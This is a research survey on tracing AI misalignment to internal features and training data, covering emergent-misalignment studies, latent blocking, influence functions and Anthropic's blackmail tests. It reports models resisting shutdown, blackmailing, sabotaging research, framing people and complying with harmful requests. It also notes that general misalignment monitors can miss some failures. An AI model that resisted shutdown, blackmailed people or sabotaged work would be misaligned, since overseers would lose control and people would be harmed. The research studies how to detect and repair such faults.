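The shutdown test on Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a good candidate, if an open model behaves similarly. Gemini often suspected that the shutdown message was part of the challenge, and editing the prompt could not settle whether this belief mattered. Let $B$ be 1 if the model believes the shutdown is real, $U$ be 1 if shutting down would leave the task unfinished, and $R$ be 1 if the model resists. Two rival high-level models are

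$$R := U \text{ and not } B \qquad\text{and}\qquad R := U.$$

In the first causal model, the trained model resists because it thinks the shutdown is a puzzle to solve. In the second, it resists in order to finish the task, whatever it believes. Suppose the trained model resists and thinks the message is a puzzle in the base run, but thinks the message is real in the source run. Replacing only the base run's $B$ with the source run's should end the resistance under the first causal model and have no effect under the second.

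The hardest part would be knowing the value of $B$ in each run. In the adding network, $a + b$ can be calculated from the input, but nobody can calculate a model's beliefs from its prompt. The researchers would have to write prompts that make one belief much more likely, then check the belief in a way that does not depend on whether the model resisted. If they relied on the model's written reasoning, they might find a representation of what the model is about to write instead of what it believes.

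They would also have to change the usual way of selecting inputs. Li and colleagues keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, and the parasite study does the same. This makes sense for studying how a network does arithmetic, but here it would discard every case of misbehaviour. The high-level model has to predict the harmful outputs as well as the harmless ones, and each prediction would have to be of a rate over many runs.

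The researchers should guard against parasites by choosing the type of alignment map in advance and running the same search for a variable that should have no influence on resistance, such as the colour of an object in the prompt. If that search also succeeds, the map is too flexible. They should report swaps that change $B$ separately from those that leave it unchanged, and test earlier locations while holding later ones fixed.

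Finally, they could repeat the search on the model from before fine-tuning. If $B$ already controls resistance in the same way there, the connection must have formed earlier in training.

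## Do the features found in misaligned models cause the misalignment?

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Such broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called *emergent misalignment*.

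It makes a good test case because researchers already know one cause near the start of the chain. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on either sound or subtly harmful advice about the same subjects. They then asked eight unrelated questions. After sound advice, at most 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, and after harmful advice, 17% to 35% were. (Rates from different studies are hard to compare, because Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, find that they depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds.)

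Training on bad examples leads the models to give bad answers, and researchers have found features inside the models that control this misbehaviour. These features might be what makes narrow training produce broad misbehaviour, or they might only pass on a change that training made elsewhere in the model.

### Latents for misaligned characters

Most of this work uses latents from sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

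$$h \approx \sum_k z_k\, d_k.$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction of latent $k$, and $z_k$ is how active that latent is. For any one token, nearly all the $z_k$ are zero.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. They then narrowed the latents down to ten:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that can elicit misaligned answers, and selected the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most.
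2. They *steered* the original model with each of these latents, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activation at every token: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d_k$.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest control over misalignment, adjusting $\alpha$ for each so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

Adding any of the ten directions made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotes from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks in which a user asks a model to play a character with no rules. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

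The toxic persona latent also works as a warning sign. The change in its activation separated all the misaligned models examined from all the aligned ones. The activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still scored zero for misalignment.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens such characters, including their other habits. Some reasoning models that were rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning, although such a statement can itself be a symptom of the misalignment.

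### What steering tests

Steering shows that a latent can change the model's behaviour, but not that the latent is the source of the misalignment. Similarly, setting a duct's fan by hand changes the airflow even when the fault is elsewhere in the system.

Researchers choose the steering strength $\alpha$ for its effect on behaviour, and fine-tuning may have changed the latent by much less. When Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B with a single latent related to jailbreaks, 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The size of a steering effect therefore does not measure how much the latent contributed to misalignment in the fine-tuned model.

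Random edits often did as well as targeted ones in Wang and Veitch's experiments, but persona latents do better than random latents. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues compared latents they had chosen for their meaning with 50 random ones from the same pool of latents that fine-tuning had changed most. At its most effective strength, the average chosen latent made 2.2% to 4.6% of answers misaligned, depending on the model, while the average random latent made at most 0.2% misaligned. The averages are low because only about a fifth of the chosen latents worked at all.

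The amount that fine-tuning changed a latent did not predict how well the latent steered the model, and a latent's ability to cause misalignment did not predict its ability to suppress it. The latents that were best at making Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B misaligned did not consistently realign the misaligned versions.

### Latents that could cause an output and latents that did

Wang and colleagues' method tests only the latents that changed most, so it can miss one that changed little but mattered a lot. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead tried choosing latents by attribution in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (December 2025).

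They took a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and found prompts that it sometimes answered well and sometimes badly. This gave them 35 pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned, to the same prompts. For each answer, they scored latent $i$ at prompt token $t$ by

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr).$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. The loss falls as the answer becomes more probable. The score is the first-order approximation used in attribution patching. They averaged it over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the aligned answer's score from the misaligned answer's.

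The two factors separate what a latent *could* cause from what it *did* cause. The first, $-(g_t \cdot d_i)$, is how strongly the latent would promote the answer if it became more active. The second is how far the latent was from its usual level on this prompt. Suppose latent A has factors of 5 and 0, and latent B has factors of 1 and 3. Steering with A would have the larger effect for a given strength, but A scores 0 because it was at its usual level. B scores 3, so of the two, only B helped to cause the answer.

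Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered with the top 100 latents by attribution and the top 100 by change in activation. The attribution list contained more latents that could steer towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. Using 148 pairs of answers, they found the same in a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

This is good evidence that the latents that changed most are often not the most important. It is weaker evidence that the attribution found what *did* cause the answers, because steering mainly tests what a latent could cause. A more direct test would be to return each latent to its usual level, generate new answers and count how many were still misaligned.

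The scores also have two limitations. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the prompt's activations are identical. The comparison can therefore show what made bad answers likely, but not why the model gave one on this occasion, which was due to chance. And if $\bar a$ comes from the misaligned model itself, a latent that fine-tuning raised equally on every prompt will score zero, as the duct's pressure reading did.

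The same latent ranked first in both cases. It responds to heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. But if one latent can produce both behaviours, something else in the two models must explain why one became malicious and the other too agreeable.

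### Latents that training weakened

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examines the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. The one that fell furthest is normally very active at the marker that opens each assistant turn, and it seems to represent the model's usual helpful manner. Restoring its activity reduced misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models.

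Suppressing many of the latents that best repaired the misaligned models did little to make the original model misaligned. OpenAI therefore distinguishes latents that drive misalignment from latents that protect against it. This may be because the assistant and the malicious character compete to shape the model's responses. Weakening the assistant would then have little effect unless another character was strong enough to replace it, while strengthening the assistant could be enough to displace the malicious character.

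A successful repair therefore does not show which change came first. Neither change can have caused the other while the model processed a single token, because the autoencoder computes all its latents from the same layer. Whatever raised one group of latents and lowered the other must lie in that layer's computation, in earlier layers, or in text the model had already written.

### Three models with the same attention heads

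In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct three times with LoRA, once each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. For each model, they computed a misalignment direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts.

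They then looked for the attention heads that push the model in this direction. They copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activation at layer 23 moved towards the misalignment direction. For each model, they kept the five heads, out of 368 in the earlier layers, that moved it furthest. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

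To test whether these heads affect behaviour, they replaced the five heads' outputs in each fine-tuned model with the original model's while it was writing its answers. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers:

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
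| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads beat all ten random sets in every model, and the answers did not become less coherent. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the exact size of the advantage over random heads is uncertain. For the medical model, it could be anywhere from 2 to 20 percentage points.

The heads matter, but they may not be where the misalignment starts. Haseeb and Tahir say they could trace the misalignment direction at layer 23, but that choosing this layer does not identify where the misalignment first arises. All the selected heads are in layers 17 to 22, and this kind of patching tends to find the largest effects just before the traced layer. Weight patching could separate the heads that training changed from those that pass on a change from an earlier layer.

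The three models may also share heads because they were trained on similar data, all of it bad advice, and started from the same model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier study of shared directions, in which the updates that converged had a common starting point.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment directions were much less similar when the training data differed more. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate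 to 15.28%.

They also doubt that these models have switched to a generally evil character. In 12 combinations of model and training data, a fine-tuned model behaved worse on prompts that the *original* model had represented as more similar to the training data (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness). Models simply told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. This is evidence against a character that is equally active on all prompts, but a persona latent could still cause the misbehaviour if it were more active on prompts more similar to the training data.

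### Blocking the latents during training

Steering a finished model shows whether latents can control misalignment. A stricter test is to train the model on the bad examples while preventing those latents from changing. If misalignment can arise only through them, the model should learn the narrow task and stay well behaved otherwise.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 32. They fine-tuned the model on incorrect financial advice and identified the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most. To find latents that could both make the original model misaligned and repair the fine-tuned one, they steered with each of the 500 and selected 20.

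They then started again from the original model and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2\Bigr].$$

$K^+$ is the set of selected latents that had risen in the misaligned model, and $K^-$ is the set that had fallen. $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is the latent's activation in a frozen copy of the original model run on the same text. If a latent in $K^+$ is at 0.3 in the original and rises to 0.5, the penalty is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If it falls to 0.1, there is no penalty. $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

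Without the penalty, one pass through the financial data raised misalignment from 0% to 40% on prompts that Ustaomeroglu and Qu had not used to select the latents. With $\lambda$ at 1,000, the rate was 21% and coherence barely dropped. At 100,000, the rate was 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent.

Penalizing the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment when the model was trained on other bad data, such as incorrect legal advice or code with security flaws. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. The models still learned the narrow task, so the penalty did not reduce misalignment simply by preventing learning.

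Blocking 20 random latents had no effect, and blocking the 20 that had changed most worked only partly. The penalty was also much less effective when the researchers shuffled which latents it kept from rising and which it kept from falling. These controls make it unlikely that just any interference with layer 20 would have worked as well.

However, the reduction in misalignment came from blocking enough latents together, not from any single latent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of blocked latents, misalignment dropped sharply at about 13, but blocking only the three latents they had added just before the drop did little.

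A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to general prompts can also still be misaligned in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found this with other repairs. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, after which it could pass the standard tests. It misbehaved again when a prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code data. Blocked models also need to be tested on prompts that resemble their training data.

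### Why did the misalignment return?

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually came back, even with a strong penalty. After two passes with $\lambda$ at 3,000, it was about 32%. The penalty itself stayed close to zero throughout, so the blocked latents had not become active again. They considered three explanations:

- *The latents changed their meaning.* Training may have altered the model's internal representations so much that the 20 latents no longer stood for the same things.
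- *Other directions in layer 20 took over.* The first 20 layers may have learned to send the same signal in a form that the penalty did not cover.
- *Later layers got around the block.* The penalty has no direct influence on layers 21 to 32, which may have learned to produce misaligned answers from an apparently normal layer 20.

The evidence that the latents kept their meaning is the weakest. The autoencoder still reconstructed layer 20's activations accurately, and earlier work found that latents usually keep their function after fine-tuning. But an autoencoder can reconstruct an activation well even if later layers have begun to use one of its latents differently.

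To test whether later layers were responsible, the researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training. Misalignment still returned, so it does not depend on changes in those layers. They may still contribute, because in the ordinary one-pass runs, freezing them let the penalty cut misalignment from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its usual level.

Two patching experiments then compared the model in which misalignment had returned with the original. In the first, the researchers replaced the activations for the prompt, one layer at a time, and let the model answer normally. Patches before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patches at layer 20 or later. They call this weak evidence, and the difference may also arise because an early patch affects the prompt's activations in every later layer, which gives the model more corrected information to draw on when it answers.

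In the second experiment, they replaced the layer 20 activation at each token the model wrote with the original model's activation for the same text. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. Layers 21 to 32 still had their altered weights, so those layers cannot produce the misalignment by themselves. But the patch replaced everything that layer 20 passed on at those tokens, so it cannot show where in the first 20 layers the signal began.

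Finally, the researchers repeated their search for latents on this model and found 20 that could still steer it, though with only about 60% of the original set's average effect. Training with an enlarged set of 100 latents, including latents from the new search, kept misalignment consistently lower. Together with the freezing and patching results, this favours the second explanation, that the model learned another route at or before layer 20.

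### Causes on the path or replaceable carriers?

Given these results, the persona latents may be real causes on the path from bad examples to bad behaviour, or they may only pass on a change that training made earlier in the network, which other features could pass on instead.

Blocking the latents, or holding them still, gives the best evidence that they cause the misalignment. The model still learned the bad advice but mostly did not become broadly misaligned, and blocking random latents made no difference. If the latents had only been by-products of the misalignment, blocking them would not have prevented it.

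The model became misaligned again without reactivating the blocked latents, so they cannot be necessary for misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had to block about 13 latents before misalignment dropped sharply, which suggests that several can have the same effect. The latents can also be used to steer models that have had no harmful fine-tuning, so fine-tuning probably changed what activates them rather than creating them.

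The readings are compatible, because something can be both a real cause and replaceable. For a given prompt, a latent in layer 20 can change only if training has changed weights in that layer or an earlier one. If those weights are included as variables, the latent is an intermediate cause rather than a root cause, because the weights affect the outcome through it. It lies on the route that training normally takes first.

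It is still uncertain how different the new route was from the old one. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites evidence that identically trained sparse autoencoders learn different features, and that a single feature may be split across several latents. The 20 blocked latents may therefore have covered only part of the original signal. If so, longer training strengthened the rest of that signal rather than finding a new route. Blocking whole groups of related directions in several layers at once would help distinguish these possibilities. If misalignment still returned, that would be much stronger evidence that the persona latents carry the misalignment but can be replaced by other features.

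Blocking the latents did not repair the fault, because the bad examples were still in the training data and the model could learn the same broad misbehaviour from them on each further pass.

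## Can misbehaviour be traced to training data?

In the emergent misalignment experiments, the researchers knew the bad examples were the cause because they had added them to the training data. Usually a developer discovers misbehaviour in a model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples and doesn't know which of them, if any, produced it. A cause in the data comes earlier than anything that patching or steering can change, because the data shape the weights.

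The most direct test is to change the data and train again:

1. Remove or correct the suspected examples.
2. Retrain from the same starting point with the same settings.
3. As a control, retrain after removing equally many examples at random, since removing any data also shortens training.
4. Compare how often the resulting models misbehave, ideally over several runs.

Since retraining for each example separately is too expensive, researchers use a cheaper method to rank the examples, then retrain to test the ranking.

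### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $L(z, \theta)$ the loss on example $z$, and $N$ the number of examples. Giving example $z_m$ an extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the best weights to

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta).$$

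Let $f$ measure the misbehaviour, for example as the log-probability of a harmful answer. The rate at which $f$ changes with $\epsilon$, starting from $\epsilon = 0$, is

$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_m, \theta^*).$$

The last gradient, with the minus sign, is the direction in which the weights would move to learn $z_m$. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse shrinks the movement in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The first gradient converts the movement into a change in $f$. Removing an example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$.

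Suppose a model fits a single weight to the numbers 2, 4 and 9 by minimising half the squared error. The best weight is their mean, 5. Here $H = 1$, and the influence of the 9 on the weight is $9 - 5 = 4$, so the formula predicts that removing it will lower the weight by $4/3 \approx 1.33$. Retraining without the 9 gives a weight of 3, a drop of 2. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be within 0.1% of the true change.

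The influence function formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights. Neural networks do not meet this assumption, because developers usually stop training earlier and many sets of weights may fit the data equally well. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that influence estimates often match retraining poorly but do approximate the effect of reweighting one example while keeping the model's weights and predictions close to their current values. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) similarly concludes that influence functions predict the result of a short period of fine-tuning, not of full retraining. An example that affected the final model by changing the course of early training could therefore get a low score.

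*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) approximated $H$ well enough to apply the formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage they found came from a science fiction story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew why they have to leave. The second most influential described a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing".

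Grosse and colleagues take such results as evidence that the model was imitating behaviour described in its training text. But they searched only a fraction of that text, and influence was generally spread over many passages. They also checked their scores against the local quantity that Bae and colleagues identified, so the check does not show whether a model trained without the Hal story would have consented.

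### Do the scores predict what retraining does?

Early results were discouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most tasks, partly because a change in a model's weights need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, got better results with emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and ranked the examples by their influence on misaligned answers to other questions. They then retrained the model 12 times for each way of removing data:

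| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| 20% at random | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The ranking contains information, since removing the top and bottom fifths had opposite effects. But the model was still badly misaligned when trained without the most influential examples. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, was enough to produce roughly the full rate of misalignment. Because so many examples can cause the misalignment, removing a modest number of them could not end it, however they were ranked.

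The most influential examples also differed between models, and for some datasets two models' rankings were negatively correlated. Paulo and colleagues could not fully explain what made an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples by these properties changed misalignment less than selecting them by score.

Influential examples may not resemble the behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern. They checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly when the model trained with them used the pattern correctly. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt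 himself", the figure was at most 30%, compared with 100% for a simple word-matching search. Many of the other high-ranked sentences were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". An investigator who looks only for examples of the misbehaviour may therefore dismiss examples that helped produce it.

### Probe-based data attribution

A *probe* here is a direction $v$ in activation space that represents a behaviour. Probe-based attribution scores each training example by how far learning it would push the model in that direction. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show that this is a simplified influence function:

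1. Let $f$ be the activation's component along the probe, $v \cdot a$, instead of the probability of one particular answer.
2. Replace $H$ with the identity matrix, which ignores resistance from the other examples.
3. Ignore how the shared weights carry a change from one text to another. The score becomes $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z_m)$, where the gradient is now taken with respect to the activation.
4. Approximate that gradient by comparing the answer in the training data, $y_m$, with the one the model already gives, $y'_m$.

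For an example with prompt $x_m$, the result is

$$\text{score}(z_m) = v \cdot \bigl[a(x_m, y_m) - a(x_m, y'_m)\bigr].$$

If the training answer has a component of 0.7 along the probe and the model's own answer has 0.2, the score is 0.5. If the model already answers the way the example would teach it to, the score is near zero because there is little to learn.

Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for an influence function. When Kowal and colleagues removed the top examples and retrained, the two methods often did about equally well. But steps 2 and 3 discard much of the information about how training works, so the ranking still needs to be tested by retraining without the top examples.

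Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the persona latents behind emergent misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on these documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The stories may still have helped to form the latents during the original training, but their content alone was not enough to cause misalignment during fine-tuning.

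### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 7B

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies a version of this method to a failure in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had planted. The model's developers had trained it first on example answers and then by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that it favours the accepted answer over the rejected one.

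After DPO, the model began to comply with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction. When asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, it always refused. With "(no more than 50 words)" added, it complied in 95% of attempts. Before DPO, it had refused both versions every time.

The researchers traced this behaviour as follows:

1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that produced a harmful answer only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction.
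2. For each, they ran the pre-DPO model on the harmful answer and on the earlier refusal, averaged its activations over each answer, and subtracted the second average from the first. The mean of the 150 differences was the probe.
3. For every pair in the DPO data, they computed the same kind of difference between the accepted and rejected answers.
4. They ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the probe's direction.

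Adding the probe to the pre-DPO model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests, but again only when the requests included a formatting instruction. In the highest-ranked training pairs, the accepted answer complied with an offensive or sexually explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

Goodfire then changed the data and repeated DPO from the same starting point. Removing the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63% on 120 separate prompts. For comparison, Goodfire also ranked the pairs using a language model that rated each answer's toxicity and a gradient-based method similar to an influence function, and removed random pairs as a control. Removing pairs by any of the three rankings reduced the behaviour. The probe did best with 30,000 pairs removed, but the other two did better at the smallest number tested. Once built, the probe cost about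 \$30 to run on the full dataset, compared with \$320 for the gradient method and \$500 for the toxicity ratings.

Two other changes had larger effects but are harder to interpret. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%. The swap removes the suspected cause but also trains the model to refuse, so part of the reduction may come from that training. Dropping every pair that included an answer from any of four of the 20 language models used to write the answers reduced harmful answers by 84%, but probably removed far more than 30,000 pairs.

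The developers built the pairs from answers that GPT-4o had graded, accepting the highest-scoring one for each prompt. If the grading favoured compliance over refusal, it is the root cause, and anyone who builds a new dataset the same way will reproduce the fault.

### Misalignment from harmless examples

A toxicity rating could find many of the bad pairs in the OLMo data because they looked bad. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety when no example looks harmful. They use gradients to find examples that content filters miss.

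Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, deliberately made such a dataset. They paired situations in which a behaviour is appropriate with similar situations in which it is not. For example, it is good to advise researchers to keep their data so that others can check the results, but an app developer who follows the same advice with users' personal data may violate their privacy. For each of three pairings, a language model wrote 1,000 training examples from the appropriate situation and 1,000 test questions from the other. A second model judged the training examples, and the researchers discarded the few it considered misaligned, generally under 1%.

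They then fine-tuned four models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on each set. The ranges cover all four:

| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

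The researchers call this *context confusion*. They had written the test questions to resemble the training examples, so the rates may overstate the risk from ordinary data. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. They also found the effect using Dolly, an existing dataset, from which they selected 391 harmless questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Fine-tuning on these produced more discriminatory answers to questions about people than fine-tuning on 391 random Dolly examples.

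A search for bad examples would miss this cause because the data contains none. General safety tests would probably miss it too, since the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to at most 2% of the standard emergent misalignment questions. In the privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 good answers about users' privacy brought misalignment back to its original level. The fault is therefore partly that the data included examples of the behaviour but none of where it should stop. An influence function might still give the harmless examples high scores, because it does not depend on how they look, but it cannot score missing examples.

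Context confusion also seems to work differently inside the model from emergent misalignment. Bakman and colleagues computed a misalignment direction for each pairing and found that the directions were almost unrelated, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment had reported cosine similarities above 0.8 between models trained on different data. Li and colleagues also found unrelated directions for medical advice and insecure code. The directions may partly reflect the topics of the bad answers, but a monitor that checks for one general misalignment direction would probably miss this kind of failure.

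Their explanation is that the model represents the two situations similarly, so training that changes its response to one also changes its response to the other. To test this, they subtracted the average representation of the test questions from the model's activations during fine-tuning. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases, and the model still learned most of what the training examples taught.

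### "Teaching Claude Why"

Anthropic came to suspect a gap in its own training data after finding that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail people in tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- The behaviour had generalised badly from other training, such as training in capabilities.
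- Safety training had not covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the original training on large amounts of text.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's harmlessness training was ordinary chat, while in the tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email. They suggest that it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

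These results support the third explanation but do not prove it, because good stories might help regardless of what caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues' main evidence against the first two explanations is that alignment improved during further reinforcement learning, even in a model trained without the new data. But this reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it is only weak evidence about the effects of capabilities training.

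Their comparison of repairs is more conclusive. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
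| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In every training case in the second row, the AI refused an opportunity to misbehave that was very similar to those in the tests, but training on these cases made only a modest difference. For the third row, the researchers instructed the model to think about matters such as honesty and human oversight when writing the training answers, then deleted the instructions before training. Both rows used the same kind of cases, and the AI behaved well in both, so the improvement in the third row probably came from the reasons the AI gave.

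The advice data were much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Claude had also rewritten each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, so the format alone does not explain the result.

Training on cases like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits overall. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

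Kutasov and colleagues describe training on such cases as likely to "narrowly fix the symptom". If the fault is a general lack of guidance about acting alone, examples of refusals in one kind of scenario supply only a small part of that guidance, while reasons can apply to situations that aren't in the data. Training on the tests also makes the tests less useful for detecting the fault. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work.

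New tests can show whether a gap remains. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Finding out whether these have the same origin as the blackmail would require separate experiments.

### Joint causes and substitutes

Removing one example at a time can fail to find a cause that consists of many examples together. Suppose a model becomes misaligned whenever its data include at least 300 bad examples, and the dataset has 6,000 of them. Removing any one changes nothing, so even a perfect measurement of its individual effect would be zero. Removing 20% of them would not help either, since 4,800 would remain. Shapley values would credit each bad example equally, but they require retraining on many different subsets, which Kowal and colleagues say takes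 too much compute even for small models. The same problem could explain why removing the top examples achieved so little in Paulo and colleagues' work, though their results are not quite this extreme.

Other data can also substitute for whatever the investigator removes. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and identified the facts it had learned. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of each fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a new model. By their figures, it still knew roughly 60% of the facts. Their filters missed some sentences, and the model could guess some answers from related facts. The removed examples may therefore have contributed to misbehaviour even if it persists after retraining. Similarly, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked latents inside the network, misalignment returned by another route.

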